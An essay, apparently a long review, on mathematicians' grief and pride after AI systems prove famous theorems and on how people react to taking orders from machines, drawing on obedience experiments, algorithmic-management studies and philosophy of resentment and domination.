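*Math, Beauty, and Ego* (A.T., 2026) gives the frankest account of losing rank. A.T., an undergraduate in the United Kingdom, did well in school competitions and loved being better than other people at hard mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, a skill that had taken years to acquire was suddenly no longer rare, and perhaps no longer valuable. The student took a train to the Japanese coast and went running in the rain to get away from it.

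The essay describes similar motives in much more famous mathematicians. G. H. Hardy admitted that as a boy he wanted to beat other boys, and that mathematics seemed the most decisive way to do it. After John Conway discovered a new number system, he spent six weeks thinking partly about how beautiful it was and partly about how clever he was to have found it. Timothy Gowers wrote that he became a mathematician mainly because he dreamed of solving unsolved problems, the more famous the better.

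Hume and Nozick would have expected all this, but rank explains less of the distress than it seems to. If a newcomer is better than all 10,000 mathematicians in a field, each of them drops by only one place. Mathematicians had already lived for decades with people like Tao, who are far better than nearly everyone else, and few gave up. But even the greatest human mathematician solves only a small number of famous problems in a career and leaves the rest for others, whereas OpenAI released hundreds of proofs in a month.

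Ordinary users can also do what only a few experts could do before. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, mentions Shanmu Jin, a Chinese medical resident who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professionals had failed to solve for decades. The best mathematicians are as good as they were and still better than their colleagues, but the theorems they were proud of no longer meet Hume's condition of rarity.

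The computer scientist Scott Aaronson separated the loss of rank from the loss of being needed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes his remark that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned", which is about the rank of the whole species. He also wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Being needed doesn't depend only on skill, since a village's only doctor is needed even if she is mediocre, and an excellent doctor in a city full of them may not be.

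Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 2022, said he cried so hard after OpenAI's October release that he woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. He is not in danger of obscurity, and probably not of unemployment. He had not become worse at mathematics or dropped in rank among humans, so Nozick's theory has trouble explaining his grief. Rawls's theory explains it better, because his idea of self-respect includes confidence that you can carry out your plans. A plan to solve certain problems fails if somebody else solves them first, however able you are.

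Younger people have more to fear. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard collected several reactions in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. One postdoctoral researcher was thinking of leaving research because of what it was about to become. A doctoral student had been stuck on one step of an argument until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was. Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, spoke at Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He warned an audience of about 150 that the profession they were training for might not exist by the time they graduated. Someone in that audience would find it hard to tell shame from ordinary worry about earning a living.

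Hardly anyone in these accounts describes Promethean shame. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes the person who comes closest, a doctoral student named Kirwin Hampshire. He feared that human mathematicians would soon be obsolete beside systems with far greater speed and memory, and wrote of a "profound spiritual crisis". But he dreaded that doing mathematics would become a quaint craft, which again has more to do with being needed than with shame. The word "grief" appears far more often than "shame" in these accounts. This is only weak evidence against Anders, because people who are ashamed tend not to publish essays about it.

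### Discovery as a conversation

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, cried during an interview. When Thompson asked him why, he talked about Archimedes, who predicted in a letter to Eratosthenes more than two thousand years ago that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels as though the letter was addressed to people like him. Thompson concludes that science is both a craft and a conversation between generations. He thinks AI is brilliant at the craft, but that a company interrupts the conversation when it publishes several hundred proofs at once.

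Some mathematicians have surely wept over bruised egos, as Thompson says, but Strogatz's complaint is different. He could make it even if he had never proved a theorem, and he might make it about a branch of mathematics in which he never competed.

It is less clear how much has ended. Students who work out a proof as an exercise often enjoy it very much, even though someone else found it long ago. Knowing that Archimedes and Gauss were better mathematicians didn't take away that private pleasure, and AI shouldn't make much difference to it either. But AI can take away the chance of being the first to see something, and the hope that another person will be the next to take up your unfinished problem.

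AI results have also often taught mathematicians less than a human discovery would. Peter Scholze, another Fields Medallist, gives the example of elliptic curves, a type of equation. Mathematicians compete to find curves of high "rank", roughly the number of independent solutions a curve has in fractions. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank 29, they explained the geometry behind it. The more recent curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations. "We didn't *learn* anything really," Scholze said, which would mean that the discovery mathematicians would have enjoyed most has yet to be made.

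### Complaints about credit and conduct

Some of the anger is about how companies behaved. According to Quanta Magazine, the Navier–Stokes announcement immediately started a controversy over authorship and standards. Howlett says mathematicians produced the proof with an opaque combination of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When it emerged that OpenAI was holding many unpublished results, an independent committee of senior mathematicians asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders couldn't use, and to release their results responsibly. It also suggested that the companies pay for the work of understanding the results. Strogatz said colleagues were accusing the companies of "strip-mining" the subject.

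These complaints are directed at people, and many of them would be just as strong if the machines were worse at mathematics. A company that announces a theorem without crediting the people whose ideas it used wrongs them, whether a superhuman model or an intern supplied the last step. In the terms used earlier, such a complaint expresses resentment toward the company.

Buzzard sorts his colleagues' reactions by Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. He puts the Association for Human Mathematics, which wants to protect mathematics as a human endeavour, under denial, and the committee's requests under bargaining. He says he doesn't mean this as a criticism, and that some of these people will insist they aren't grieving at all. They have a point, because we expect a stage of grief to pass and don't usually ask whether it is correct, whereas an accusation about credit is either true or false.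 "Denial" is also a poor word for the position of Scholze, a prominent member of the association, who knows what AI can do but has said that he won't use it and will "die on that hill".

### Mathematicians who are excited

Buzzard wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics, even though Anthropic's AI beat him to a goal he cared about. He had been leading a project to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and the AI finished the job first. His previous post, from 4 September, is titled *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it*.

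Hume's distinction may explain why he is so cheerful. Someone who mainly wants a thing to exist can take joy in it whoever makes it, as a guest can enjoy a feast that someone else has provided. Only a person who wanted to be the host has reason to be disappointed. Likewise, if our doctor mainly wanted her patients to recover, the system has given her more of what she wanted, and she has lost only the satisfaction of being the cause.

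Buzzard has another reason to be pleased, however. He spent years persuading mathematicians to take Lean seriously, and AI has made it far more important. Strogatz said he was exhilarated on some days and bewildered on others. Tao and Daniel Litt, a professor at Toronto, have said more about the future of mathematics than about anyone's pride in it. Tao has predicted that the mathematical community will come out of the crisis stronger, and Litt is broadly optimistic that mathematics will flourish if it reforms its institutions.

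### Lee Sedol's retirement and human chess

Board game players faced this earlier. Lee Sedol, who had resolved to study more after losing to AlphaGo, retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the world's best player, there would still be an entity that nobody could beat. He may have had other reasons, since he was also in a dispute with the Korean professional association, and top Go players are often past their best by their mid-thirties.

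Most other professionals carried on, and their records show that they have been playing better than ever. They had lost their place at the top of the game as completely as Lee had. The difference seems to be whom they compared themselves with. Lee counted the machine among his competitors, so being the best human no longer meant being the best. Players who compare themselves only with other humans can still be proud of winning a title.

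Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Many people still play, and the website Chess.com had more than 100 million members by the end of 2022. Spectators still admire the winner of a human tournament, even though a free program on their laptops shows them the winner's mistakes.

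Rawls could explain this. Chess players form associations in which people appreciate one another's efforts, and the absolute level of play doesn't matter much. But the associations also depend on the rule that players may study with programs and may not consult them during a game. In correspondence chess, which people play over weeks or months, the main international federation allows players to use programs during games, and nearly every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. The players are still skilled, but their skill no longer has much effect on the result.

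Some mathematicians are trying to make a similar rule. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated work, and they can also choose to give up AI in their research altogether. This is harder than in chess because a theorem can be proved for the first time only once, whereas machines can play any number of chess games without leaving fewer for people. The association also can't stop nonmembers from using AI, so one of them could use it to solve a conjecture that members have spent ten years working on without AI.

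The other difference is that nobody needs the result of a chess game. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but then they wouldn't be playing golf. Mathematicians used to struggle because there was no other way to find a proof, but AI can now find proofs for many problems. Mathematicians who carry on without it are doing something more like playing a game. That needn't make their work worthless, because people devote their lives to games, but many mathematicians didn't expect their work to become one. In medicine, a rule against using AI would be wrong, because patients would be harmed for the sake of the doctor's game.

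### Where pride survives

One would expect people to keep their pride if they value an activity for itself, and to lose it if they want to be first or to be needed. Most of these cases fit. Chess players still enjoy chess and are still proud of winning, while Lee wanted to be the best and gave up. Aaronson and Duminil-Copin each lost something that depended on a human finding the proof.

A.T.'s grief is harder to explain, because the student had always loved mathematics for its beauty, and the great theorems hadn't changed. The essay first answers that the beauty is safe and only ego is under threat. But a professor who works on the Navier–Stokes equations replied to A.T. that although contemplating beauty is always marvellous, most people wouldn't be content with that alone. The student came to agree that "ego" was the wrong word for the other things people want from mathematics, which include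 struggling with hard problems and adding something to a project that has been going on for centuries.

Valuing an activity for itself can mean at least two things. A person may value the struggle, the concentration and the moment of insight, all of which she can have whatever machines do, provided she doesn't look up the answer. Or she may value making a contribution, which depends on what others have already done, even though it isn't a matter of vanity or rank. For example, someone who carries water to a village gets the same exercise after the village installs taps, but she no longer helps anyone.

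The philosopher Logan Graves, whom Kasirzadeh also cites, thinks mathematicians should accept this. He writes that their practice will become that of priests, and later of monks, rather than researchers. Monks seem able to respect themselves without producing anything new, but unlike today's mathematicians, who chose research, they usually chose that life.

Whether an unneeded achievement deserves pride is a separate question from whether people feel it. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about some product, where difficulty depends on the effort required. On this view, a machine's success doesn't diminish the achievement of a mathematician who proves a hard theorem alone, because the proof was just as hard for her and she did it just as competently. Much of the value lies in the mathematician's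 use of her own will and reason, so the achievement can be worth a great deal even if the product is worth little.

This seems right but incomplete. A mathematician who concludes from AI's success that her earlier work was worthless is mistaken, because nobody else had done that work when she did it. Her pride in it also still meets Hume's conditions, because only a few people did anything like it. But Bradford's account also allows the value of the product to add to the value of the achievement. A proof that has no practical use and that a machine could have supplied in an hour adds less than one people were waiting for. Future achievements may therefore be worth somewhat less than similar past ones, though far from worthless.

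Older skills suggest how people's admiration will change. Cars didn't lower the prestige of running, but calculators did lower the prestige of fast, accurate arithmetic, which could once earn a person a living. This is because people mostly wanted arithmetic for its answers, whereas they wanted races to see who would win. People have always valued mathematical research partly for its answers and partly as a contest, so some kinds of mathematical skill may keep their prestige better than others.

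Buzzard thinks understanding has always mattered more in mathematics than answers. He cites a 1994 essay in which William Thurston argued that the goal of mathematics is human understanding, and says the biggest prizes have always gone to work that provided it. Cynics on social media reply that mathematicians are moving the goalposts now that AI can prove hard theorems, but Thurston made his argument decades before AI could do that. Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes two models of mathematical progress. In one, mathematics advances by solving a list of famous problems, which a machine could in principle finish. In the other, mathematics is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends partly on human purposes.

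If understanding is the goal, mathematicians still have plenty to do, starting with the proofs that AI has already produced. But for mathematicians who want to be needed, this helps only as long as machines explain their work badly. Buzzard says only that machines do so "at this point in time". If machines become excellent teachers, people will understand more mathematics than ever and owe less of that understanding to one another. Anyone who has moved her pride from proving to explaining will then face Hume's problem about taking pride in things that don't last.

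She would be safer if she took pride in understanding the subject herself, because nobody else can do that for her. This pride also passes Nozick's own test for exceptions, because it makes sense to want to understand a subject as deeply as you can without needing to understand it more deeply than anyone else. The same is true of a doctor who wants to understand disease. This offers them some comfort, but neither is likely to be paid for understanding.

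### Pride in having built the machine

Humans built these systems, and the systems learned mathematics from human writing. Perhaps a mathematician who can no longer be proud of her own theorems could be proud that her species built something that proves better ones.

Anders thought this was a fantasy. In his view, a man who sees a computer at work and exclaims how great we are to be capable of such a thing is "a clown, a figment of the imagination". A real onlooker marvels at what the machine can do. Anders argued that this is because most people had no part in designing or making the products around them. People find these products already there, to buy or do without, so the products seem to prove the inadequacy of their owners more than the owners' power.

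He was exaggerating, since many people who had nothing to do with the moon landings were proud of them. But Hume's conditions suggest that this sort of pride will usually be weak. A typical mathematician has only a slight connection to an AI system, and she shares it with nearly everyone alive. If her papers were in the training data, so were many other people's. Hume also noticed that when a good thing is only loosely connected to us, it is usually connected more closely to somebody else, whose stronger claim can weaken or even destroy ours. OpenAI and Anthropic put their names on their proofs. A mathematician who thinks these companies took her subject away from her is unlikely to feel, as a fan does when her team wins, that their success is partly hers.

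The people who built the systems have more reason for pride, because they are few and their connection to the result is close and obvious to everyone. The same goes for Levent Alpöge, who guided Claude towards its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps for the volunteers who had spent years building Lean's library. But a mathematician can't regain her own pride by being glad that theirs is justified. She can still feel joy, as Hume's guests do, and that may mean a great deal to some people who read the proof of a theorem they had wondered about all their lives.

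## How people react to taking orders from a machine

Until now our doctor has been free to ignore her diagnostic system. Suppose the hospital requires her to follow it, and lets other software decide which patients she sees and how long she spends with each. She might follow the machine's orders because she thinks they are right, because she is afraid of losing her job, or just because they are orders, which is obedience in the strict sense. Psychologists have tried to isolate this last motive by giving people instructions they have little other reason to follow.

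### Robots that tell people to carry on

In the 1960s Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks if an experimenter kept telling them to continue. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, kept the insistent experimenter but replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Two of the researchers describe the method in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants spent up to 80 minutes changing file extensions from ".jpg" to ".png". The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked, but anyone who tried to leave heard a series of prods, from a polite request to "The experiment requires that you continue". The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and a Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall robot with a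 childlike voice, for the rest.

When the actor was in charge, 86% of people carried on to the end, compared with 46% when the robot was. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that it might have been broken, but they had carried on anyway.

It isn't clear whom the participants were obeying. UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014) quotes the researchers' suggestion that participants may have shifted the authority from the robot to a person. They knew that researchers had put the robot in charge, and may have carried on to avoid letting the researchers down. But an employee whose boss is a machine also knows that people put it in charge, so the experiment resembles a real workplace in this respect.

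The robot's appearance seems to matter little. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) found that about half of participants carried on for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The share was 46% for the Nao, 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a machine that looked like a computer server. They detected no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed.

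A later Polish experiment with the same task found a smaller gap in obedience between human and machine. SWPS University reports that 63% of people obeyed a humanoid robot called Pepper and 75% obeyed a human. But those who worked for the robot renamed fewer files on average (224, compared with 355) and took longer over each one (82 seconds, compared with 23). A few people who had almost stopped probably account for much of the difference in speed, because if everyone had slowed down that much, they would have renamed about 70% fewer files, not 37% fewer. Still, people seem able to obey a machine while putting less effort into the work.

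*Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) repeated Milgram's shock experiment with a robot in place of the professor. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator. The experiment had little chance of finding a difference between the groups, because they were small and nearly everyone obeyed. A result of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 70% to 97%.

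These results show little about how obeying felt. In another experiment, researchers asked people about this after an instructor on a screen had told them to do 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% did all of them, whether the instructor was a person or a computer-generated character, and they reported similar levels of stress and shame either way.

### A rule with no reason behind it

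In all these experiments, someone supervised the participant or appeared to. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) describes an experiment without supervision. Each of the 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. But the rule was to wait for a minus sign to change to a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Half of the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half that another user of the survey website had.

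About the same share of people followed the rule attributed to ChatGPT (64.3%) as the one attributed to a human (63.9%). Given the sample size, a true gap much larger than six percentage points is unlikely. People who felt closer to whoever set the rule, human or AI, expected more compliance from others and were more influenced by these expectations.

| Task | Obeyed a person | Obeyed a machine |
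|---|---|---|
| Renaming files (Canada) | 86% | 46% |
| Renaming files (Poland) | 75% | 63% |
| Giving electric shocks | 90% | 90% |
| Doing embarrassing things | about 45% | about 45% |
| Waiting while coins disappear | 64% | 64% |

The most obvious explanation for the equal results in the coin task is that the human, a stranger on a survey website, had no more authority than the machine. In earlier experiments with the same task, the experimenter set the rule and 58% of people followed it, so perhaps people were responding to the existence of a rule and hardly cared who had made it. The gap between obedience to a human and to a machine was widest when the human was an experimenter in a lab coat, sitting in the same room. This pattern suggests that people are somewhat willing to obey anything that gives them orders, and that they defer more to certain humans. The shock experiment doesn't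 fit this pattern neatly, since its human was a professor, but it could hardly have detected any extra deference.

Putting a machine in charge can make people less willing to accept its help. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a Toronto experiment in which 32 people worked with a Pepper robot. They were more likely to trust the robot to help them when it assisted a human experimenter than when it was the experimenter itself. A doctor who willingly takes a system's advice may therefore become more reluctant to take it once the hospital puts the system in charge.

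### Instructions to treat someone badly

In another set of four experiments, with 1,701 participants, psychologists tested whether people would follow a supervisor's instruction to treat someone else unfairly. Participants in the first experiment imagined working in human resources at a company that needed to cut pay. They proposed a cut for Jamie Williams, a personal assistant and single parent who earned $38,500. Their supervisor then told them to cut Jamie's pay by $4,151, on the grounds that single parents miss more work. The supervisor, either a senior colleague or an AI program, controlled the participant's promotions and pay.

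The psychologists measured obedience much like weight on advice, by how far people moved from their first figure towards the supervisor's. People moved 31% of the way when the supervisor was human and 24% when it was an AI. Someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would end up at about $1,980 under the human and $1,760 under the AI. People also moved further for a human when they believed they were setting a real person's bonus, going 40% of the way towards a human's unfairly low figure and 29% towards an AI's.

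Two of the experiments tested why people obey humans more than AI. When the psychologists described the human supervisor as poor at planning and lacking in empathy, people moved only 26% of the way, about the same as for an AI. When they described the supervisor as thoughtful and compassionate, people moved 42%. This suggests that people obey humans more because they credit them with more of a mind. But perceived mind can't be the whole explanation, because when the psychologists gave the AI more computing power, emotions and a human voice, people saw more of a mind in it without obeying it more.

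Less obedience is a good thing here, since the instructions were unfair. The gap was largest among people who said they generally follow their superiors without question, so their habit of obedience seems to apply to people rather than to anything in authority.

### Letting a robot share out the work

Most orders at work are not pointless or nasty like those described so far, and a worker may be glad to get them if they save her trouble. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, had 24 people assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Each person worked under three arrangements: the participant decided who would do each task, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned everything.

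| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Shared | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

People were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the work, though Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like the shared arrangement best. One participant said that planning for three workers had been a headache, and another said that the robot kept out "the ego of the team leader". But another participant found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers.

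This laboratory result gives the most reason to hope that people can take direction from a better judge without resentment. But each trial lasted about 15 minutes, the participants gave up a tedious five-minute puzzle rather than part of their profession, and nobody's pay or reputation depended on the outcome. A nurse who has drawn up her ward's rota for ten years might feel differently about losing that task, and so might the colleagues who used to ask her for favours.

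In a second experiment, a human replaced the robot and pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same algorithm secretly did the planning. People thought this human liked, appreciated and trusted them more than the robot did. Yet giving the human authority over the schedule raised people's opinion of him less than giving it to the robot had. Perhaps they were more impressed by a robot that could plan because they took that ability for granted in a human.

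### Algorithms as managers

Millions of people already work under software that assigns their tasks, tracks them or rates their performance, which researchers call algorithmic management. Anna Milanez and colleagues at the OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 40% of the Japanese ones. Managers mostly thought the tools improved their decisions, but many worried that nobody was clearly accountable for the results or that they couldn't follow the software's logic. The workers under the software may feel differently.

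Some people like taking orders from a machine. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), by Bing Bai and colleagues, reports an experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collect products from the shelves according to lists. For 15 days, half of the workers got their lists from a machine and half from a human distributor, though the same rule determined who got which list. Workers who got their lists from the machine considered the process much fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked products roughly 16% to 18% faster. A human distributor can give the easy lists to friends, and workers may suspect this even when it isn't happening.

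Ride-hailing drivers have given more mixed reports. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers for *Working with Machines* (2015). The software gave drivers a few seconds to accept a passenger and no explanation for the match. Some switched the app off to avoid requests they didn't want, and many swapped theories about the algorithm in online forums. Drivers also complained that passengers gave them low ratings for things they couldn't control.

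Yet many drivers say they enjoy the work. Lindsey Cameron studied the industry for seven years and explains why in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). The software constantly offers drivers small choices, such as whether to take a ride. Some drivers follow its suggestions and others try to outwit it, but both groups come to see themselves as skilful and in control. Cameron thinks this sense of control can hide what is wrong with the job, since drivers choose between rides but have no say over pay. Her drivers are content, but that is weak evidence that people accept orders from machines, because many of them don't experience the software's directions as orders. A warehouse worker with a fixed shift and a quota has far fewer small choices to make.

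### Being judged and being heard

A human supervisor who watches you work may think you are lazy, remember it and tell others. In *Humans Judge, Algorithms Nudge* (2021), Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found that people were more willing to accept tracking of their behaviour if only technology was involved, because they expected less negative judgment and therefore felt freer.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found a similar effect when people discussed a rude remark or other small slight. Those who talked to an AI were less afraid of making a bad impression than those who talked to a human. They argue that people don't expect an AI to have the feelings or social motives that make someone's bad opinion hurt. But the AI had no power over the participants. If a machine's score decides whether our doctor keeps her job, she has reason to fear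 a low score even if she is sure the machine doesn't despise her.

This may be why other psychologists have found the opposite. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek's *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024) reports four experiments in which people recalled, experienced or imagined monitoring by an algorithm or a person. People generally felt less free under the algorithm and were more inclined to resist. They also did worse in the two experiments where they had to come up with ideas. In the last experiment, which had 814 participants, people reacted less strongly when the algorithm was meant to help workers develop instead of to evaluate them. People are probably relieved that a machine has no feelings about them when it only collects information, but much less so when the information is used to judge them.

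People also worry that algorithms overlook important things about them. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), David Newman, Fast and Derek Harmon found that people considered personnel decisions less fair if an algorithm made them than if a human made the same ones. Participants thought the algorithm ignored qualities that are hard to measure and the circumstances behind the numbers. The result held in four laboratory experiments and in a large one inside a real organisation. Judging whether someone deserves promotion requires knowing more about them than handing out lists fairly does, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from Alibaba's warehouse. A doctor may therefore welcome software that assigns night shifts but object to software that rates her bedside manner.

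Psychologists have long known that people care about how a decision is made as well as what it is. For example, people value voice, the chance to state their view to whoever decides. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind and colleagues had an experimenter set students a work target. Students thought the process fairest if they could comment before the experimenter decided, but they also thought it fairer if they could comment afterward than if they couldn't comment at all. It seems that people value being heard partly as a sign of respect.

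It is hard to know whether a machine can make people feel heard. An app clearly can't if it gives them no way to object. A language model can take objections at any hour, reply in detail and even revise its decision, and many managers do less. But if being heard matters because it shows respect, a worker who thinks the machine incapable of respect may gain only a better decision from the conversation. Some of the Canadian participants did try to be heard, arguing at length with a robot.

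The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work gives people who work through apps a right to an explanation and a human review of important automated decisions. It also forbids platforms from leaving dismissals to software alone. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it is too early to know whether it will make workers resent the software less.

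### Whom people blame

People seem to resent machines less than they resent other people. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, found that sexist hiring made people less angry when an algorithm was responsible, because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible. So when a machine takes over a decision, some of the anger may disappear instead of shifting to the employer.

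Making a machine more like a person brings back some of the resentment people feel toward human bosses. In *When Your Boss Is a Robot* (2022), Kai Chi Yam and colleagues had robots give people negative feedback. People felt more abused by a robot with more human features, and were more willing to retaliate against it. A company that gives its scheduling software a name and a friendly face may make its staff resent the software more.

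Outside the laboratory, workers mostly direct their complaints at companies. In 2023, for example, drivers won a ruling from the Amsterdam court of appeal that Uber had to explain automated decisions that had affected them, including dismissals. But workers can't sue an algorithm, and a strike works only if the company responds, so lawsuits and strikes don't reveal whom workers are angry with. To find out, researchers would have to ask workers to rate their anger at the software, the manager who uses it and the firm that bought it, which the studies described here didn't do. Whether this anger would be justified if the machine's orders were good is a separate, moral question.

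### A machine, or a better judge?

Hardly any of this research involves machines that are more capable than the people they instruct. The Nao was no better than the participants at renaming files, and ChatGPT's rule about the coins had no purpose. The AI that instructed people to cut Jamie's pay was arguably a worse judge than they were. People's reluctance to obey these machines is weak evidence of whether they would obey one that was right 90% of the time.

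Gombolay's robot planned better than the people it directed, but Gombolay and colleagues varied how much authority it had and never compared it with a robot that planned badly. Bai's team also kept the quality of the decisions constant, so their experiment was a good test of how workers respond to a machine as such, but it didn't test how they respond to a better judge.

An experiment to separate resentment of machines from resentment of more capable superiors would need four groups, with a human or a machine in charge, each either better than the participants or only equal to them. If people resented both the better human and the better machine, they would be objecting to a more capable superior, whereas if they resented both machines, they would be objecting to machines. No study seems to have done this for orders, let alone followed people for long enough to see whether resentment grows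 or fades.

The closest evidence comes from a field experiment on feedback. *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (2021), by Siliang Tong and colleagues, separated the effect of AI feedback on employees from the effect of telling them it came from an AI. The AI's feedback made employees more productive than managers' feedback did, apparently because it was better. Being told that it came from an AI made them less productive, though this effect was smaller for those who had been with the company for a long time. But feedback is closer to advice than to an order, and productivity is a poor measure of resentment, since people who resent a boss may still work hard for fear of losing their jobs.

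## Whether resentment of a benevolent superior is justified

Suppose a hospital starts requiring a doctor to follow a diagnostic system, and more of her patients recover. Her pay hasn't changed and nobody meant to humiliate her, but she resents the system anyway. She may have a real complaint, though not necessarily against the system.

### Ill will, excuses and exemptions

Philosophers usually begin with P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which argues that resentment responds more to the attitude someone shows toward us than to the harm he does. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, gives the example of a passenger on a crowded bus who steps on your toe. Your toe hurts just as much if a sudden stop threw him against you, but you have reason to resent him only if he did it on purpose or didn't care where he put his feet.

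Learning more about someone can make resentment inappropriate in two ways. We may excuse him because he slipped or didn't know, though we would normally hold him responsible. Or we may exempt him because of what he is like, as we do with a small child. An Open University course on Strawson explains that when we exempt someone, we take an "objective attitude" toward him, which leaves out some of our usual reactions. We try to manage or train him and don't expect him to answer for what he did.

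The doctor seems to have no grounds to resent a machine that helps her patients. If it is only a program that turns findings into diagnoses, it has no attitude toward her. If it is more like an agent and wants her patients to recover, it has shown her no ill will.

But resentment of a superior who means well can sometimes be justified. A physician who hides a bad prognosis from a patient to spare him distress may be kind, and even right that the news would upset him. The patient can still resent it, because the physician treated his wishes about his own life as if they didn't count. If a machine can care about people, it can presumably disregard them too, so taking its benevolence more seriously makes it harder to exempt the machine from resentment.

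The objection to paternalism supports a patient's resentment more than a doctor's. When an AI system overrules a doctor's diagnosis for a patient's sake, it isn't deciding what is good for the doctor, and she never had the kind of claim to the last word about his illness that he has about his own treatment. She would have a better complaint if the system cut her hours because it had calculated that she needed more sleep.

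### Ressentiment

Nietzsche used the French word *ressentiment* for something different. In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887) he described people who can't strike back at those above them and so make a virtue of their weakness. They call their inability to take revenge forgiveness, and their submission obedience. In *Ressentiment*, Scheler (1915) says this state of mind develops when a person feels envy, spite or a desire for revenge, believes she is powerless to act on it, and suppresses it. The feeling then outlasts its cause and attaches to other things. A servant escapes this if he can curse his master in the next room instead of having to hide his anger.

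To resent someone is to believe that they have done wrong. Ressentiment requires only hostility and a sense of powerlessness, so a doctor could develop it toward a machine that had never wronged her, perhaps out of envy. According to Scheler, one sign of it is that the person doesn't really want her demands met, because she would lose the pleasure of complaining. If the hospital let the doctor overrule the machine whenever she gave a written reason, and this disappointed her, being overruled probably wasn't what bothered her.

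Scheler thought ressentiment grows with the gap between people's official standing and their actual power. He expected little of it where people really are equal or in a caste society where they accept their rank. He expected the most where everyone has the same rights but some have far more power, property and education. He had no measurements to support this, and his claim about caste is doubtful, since people who hide their anger can look as if they accept their rank.

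Still, if Scheler is right, doctors who are told they are in charge but must justify every departure from the software will become more bitter than technicians who are told plainly in their contracts that the machine decides, because the doctors have standing without power. A hospital group could test this by describing the same job in both ways.

A complaint isn't refuted by showing that it comes from ressentiment, because a slave's bitterness doesn't change the fact that he is enslaved. Contentment doesn't refute a complaint either. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* explains that republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic, consider a slave unfree even if he is blissfully unaware of his servitude. Their idea of freedom is the basis of the best-known argument against living under a benevolent machine.

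### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has since said that he would like that. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that being kept this way would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. He relied on Philip Pettit's view that you are free only if nobody has unchecked power over your choices. Pettit compares a person under such power to a horse that can go wherever it likes only because its rider allows it.

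Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in roughly these steps:

1. Freedom is worth wanting.
2. Anyone who wants freedom has to want a life in which nothing dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

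The second step follows from Pettit's definition of freedom. Someone who thinks you are free whenever nobody is actually stopping you would reject this step, since a friendly machine might never stop you. In the fourth step, "arbitrary" means that the person on the receiving end has no control over the interference. A superintelligence could therefore interfere arbitrarily even though it would presumably have excellent reasons for whatever it did.

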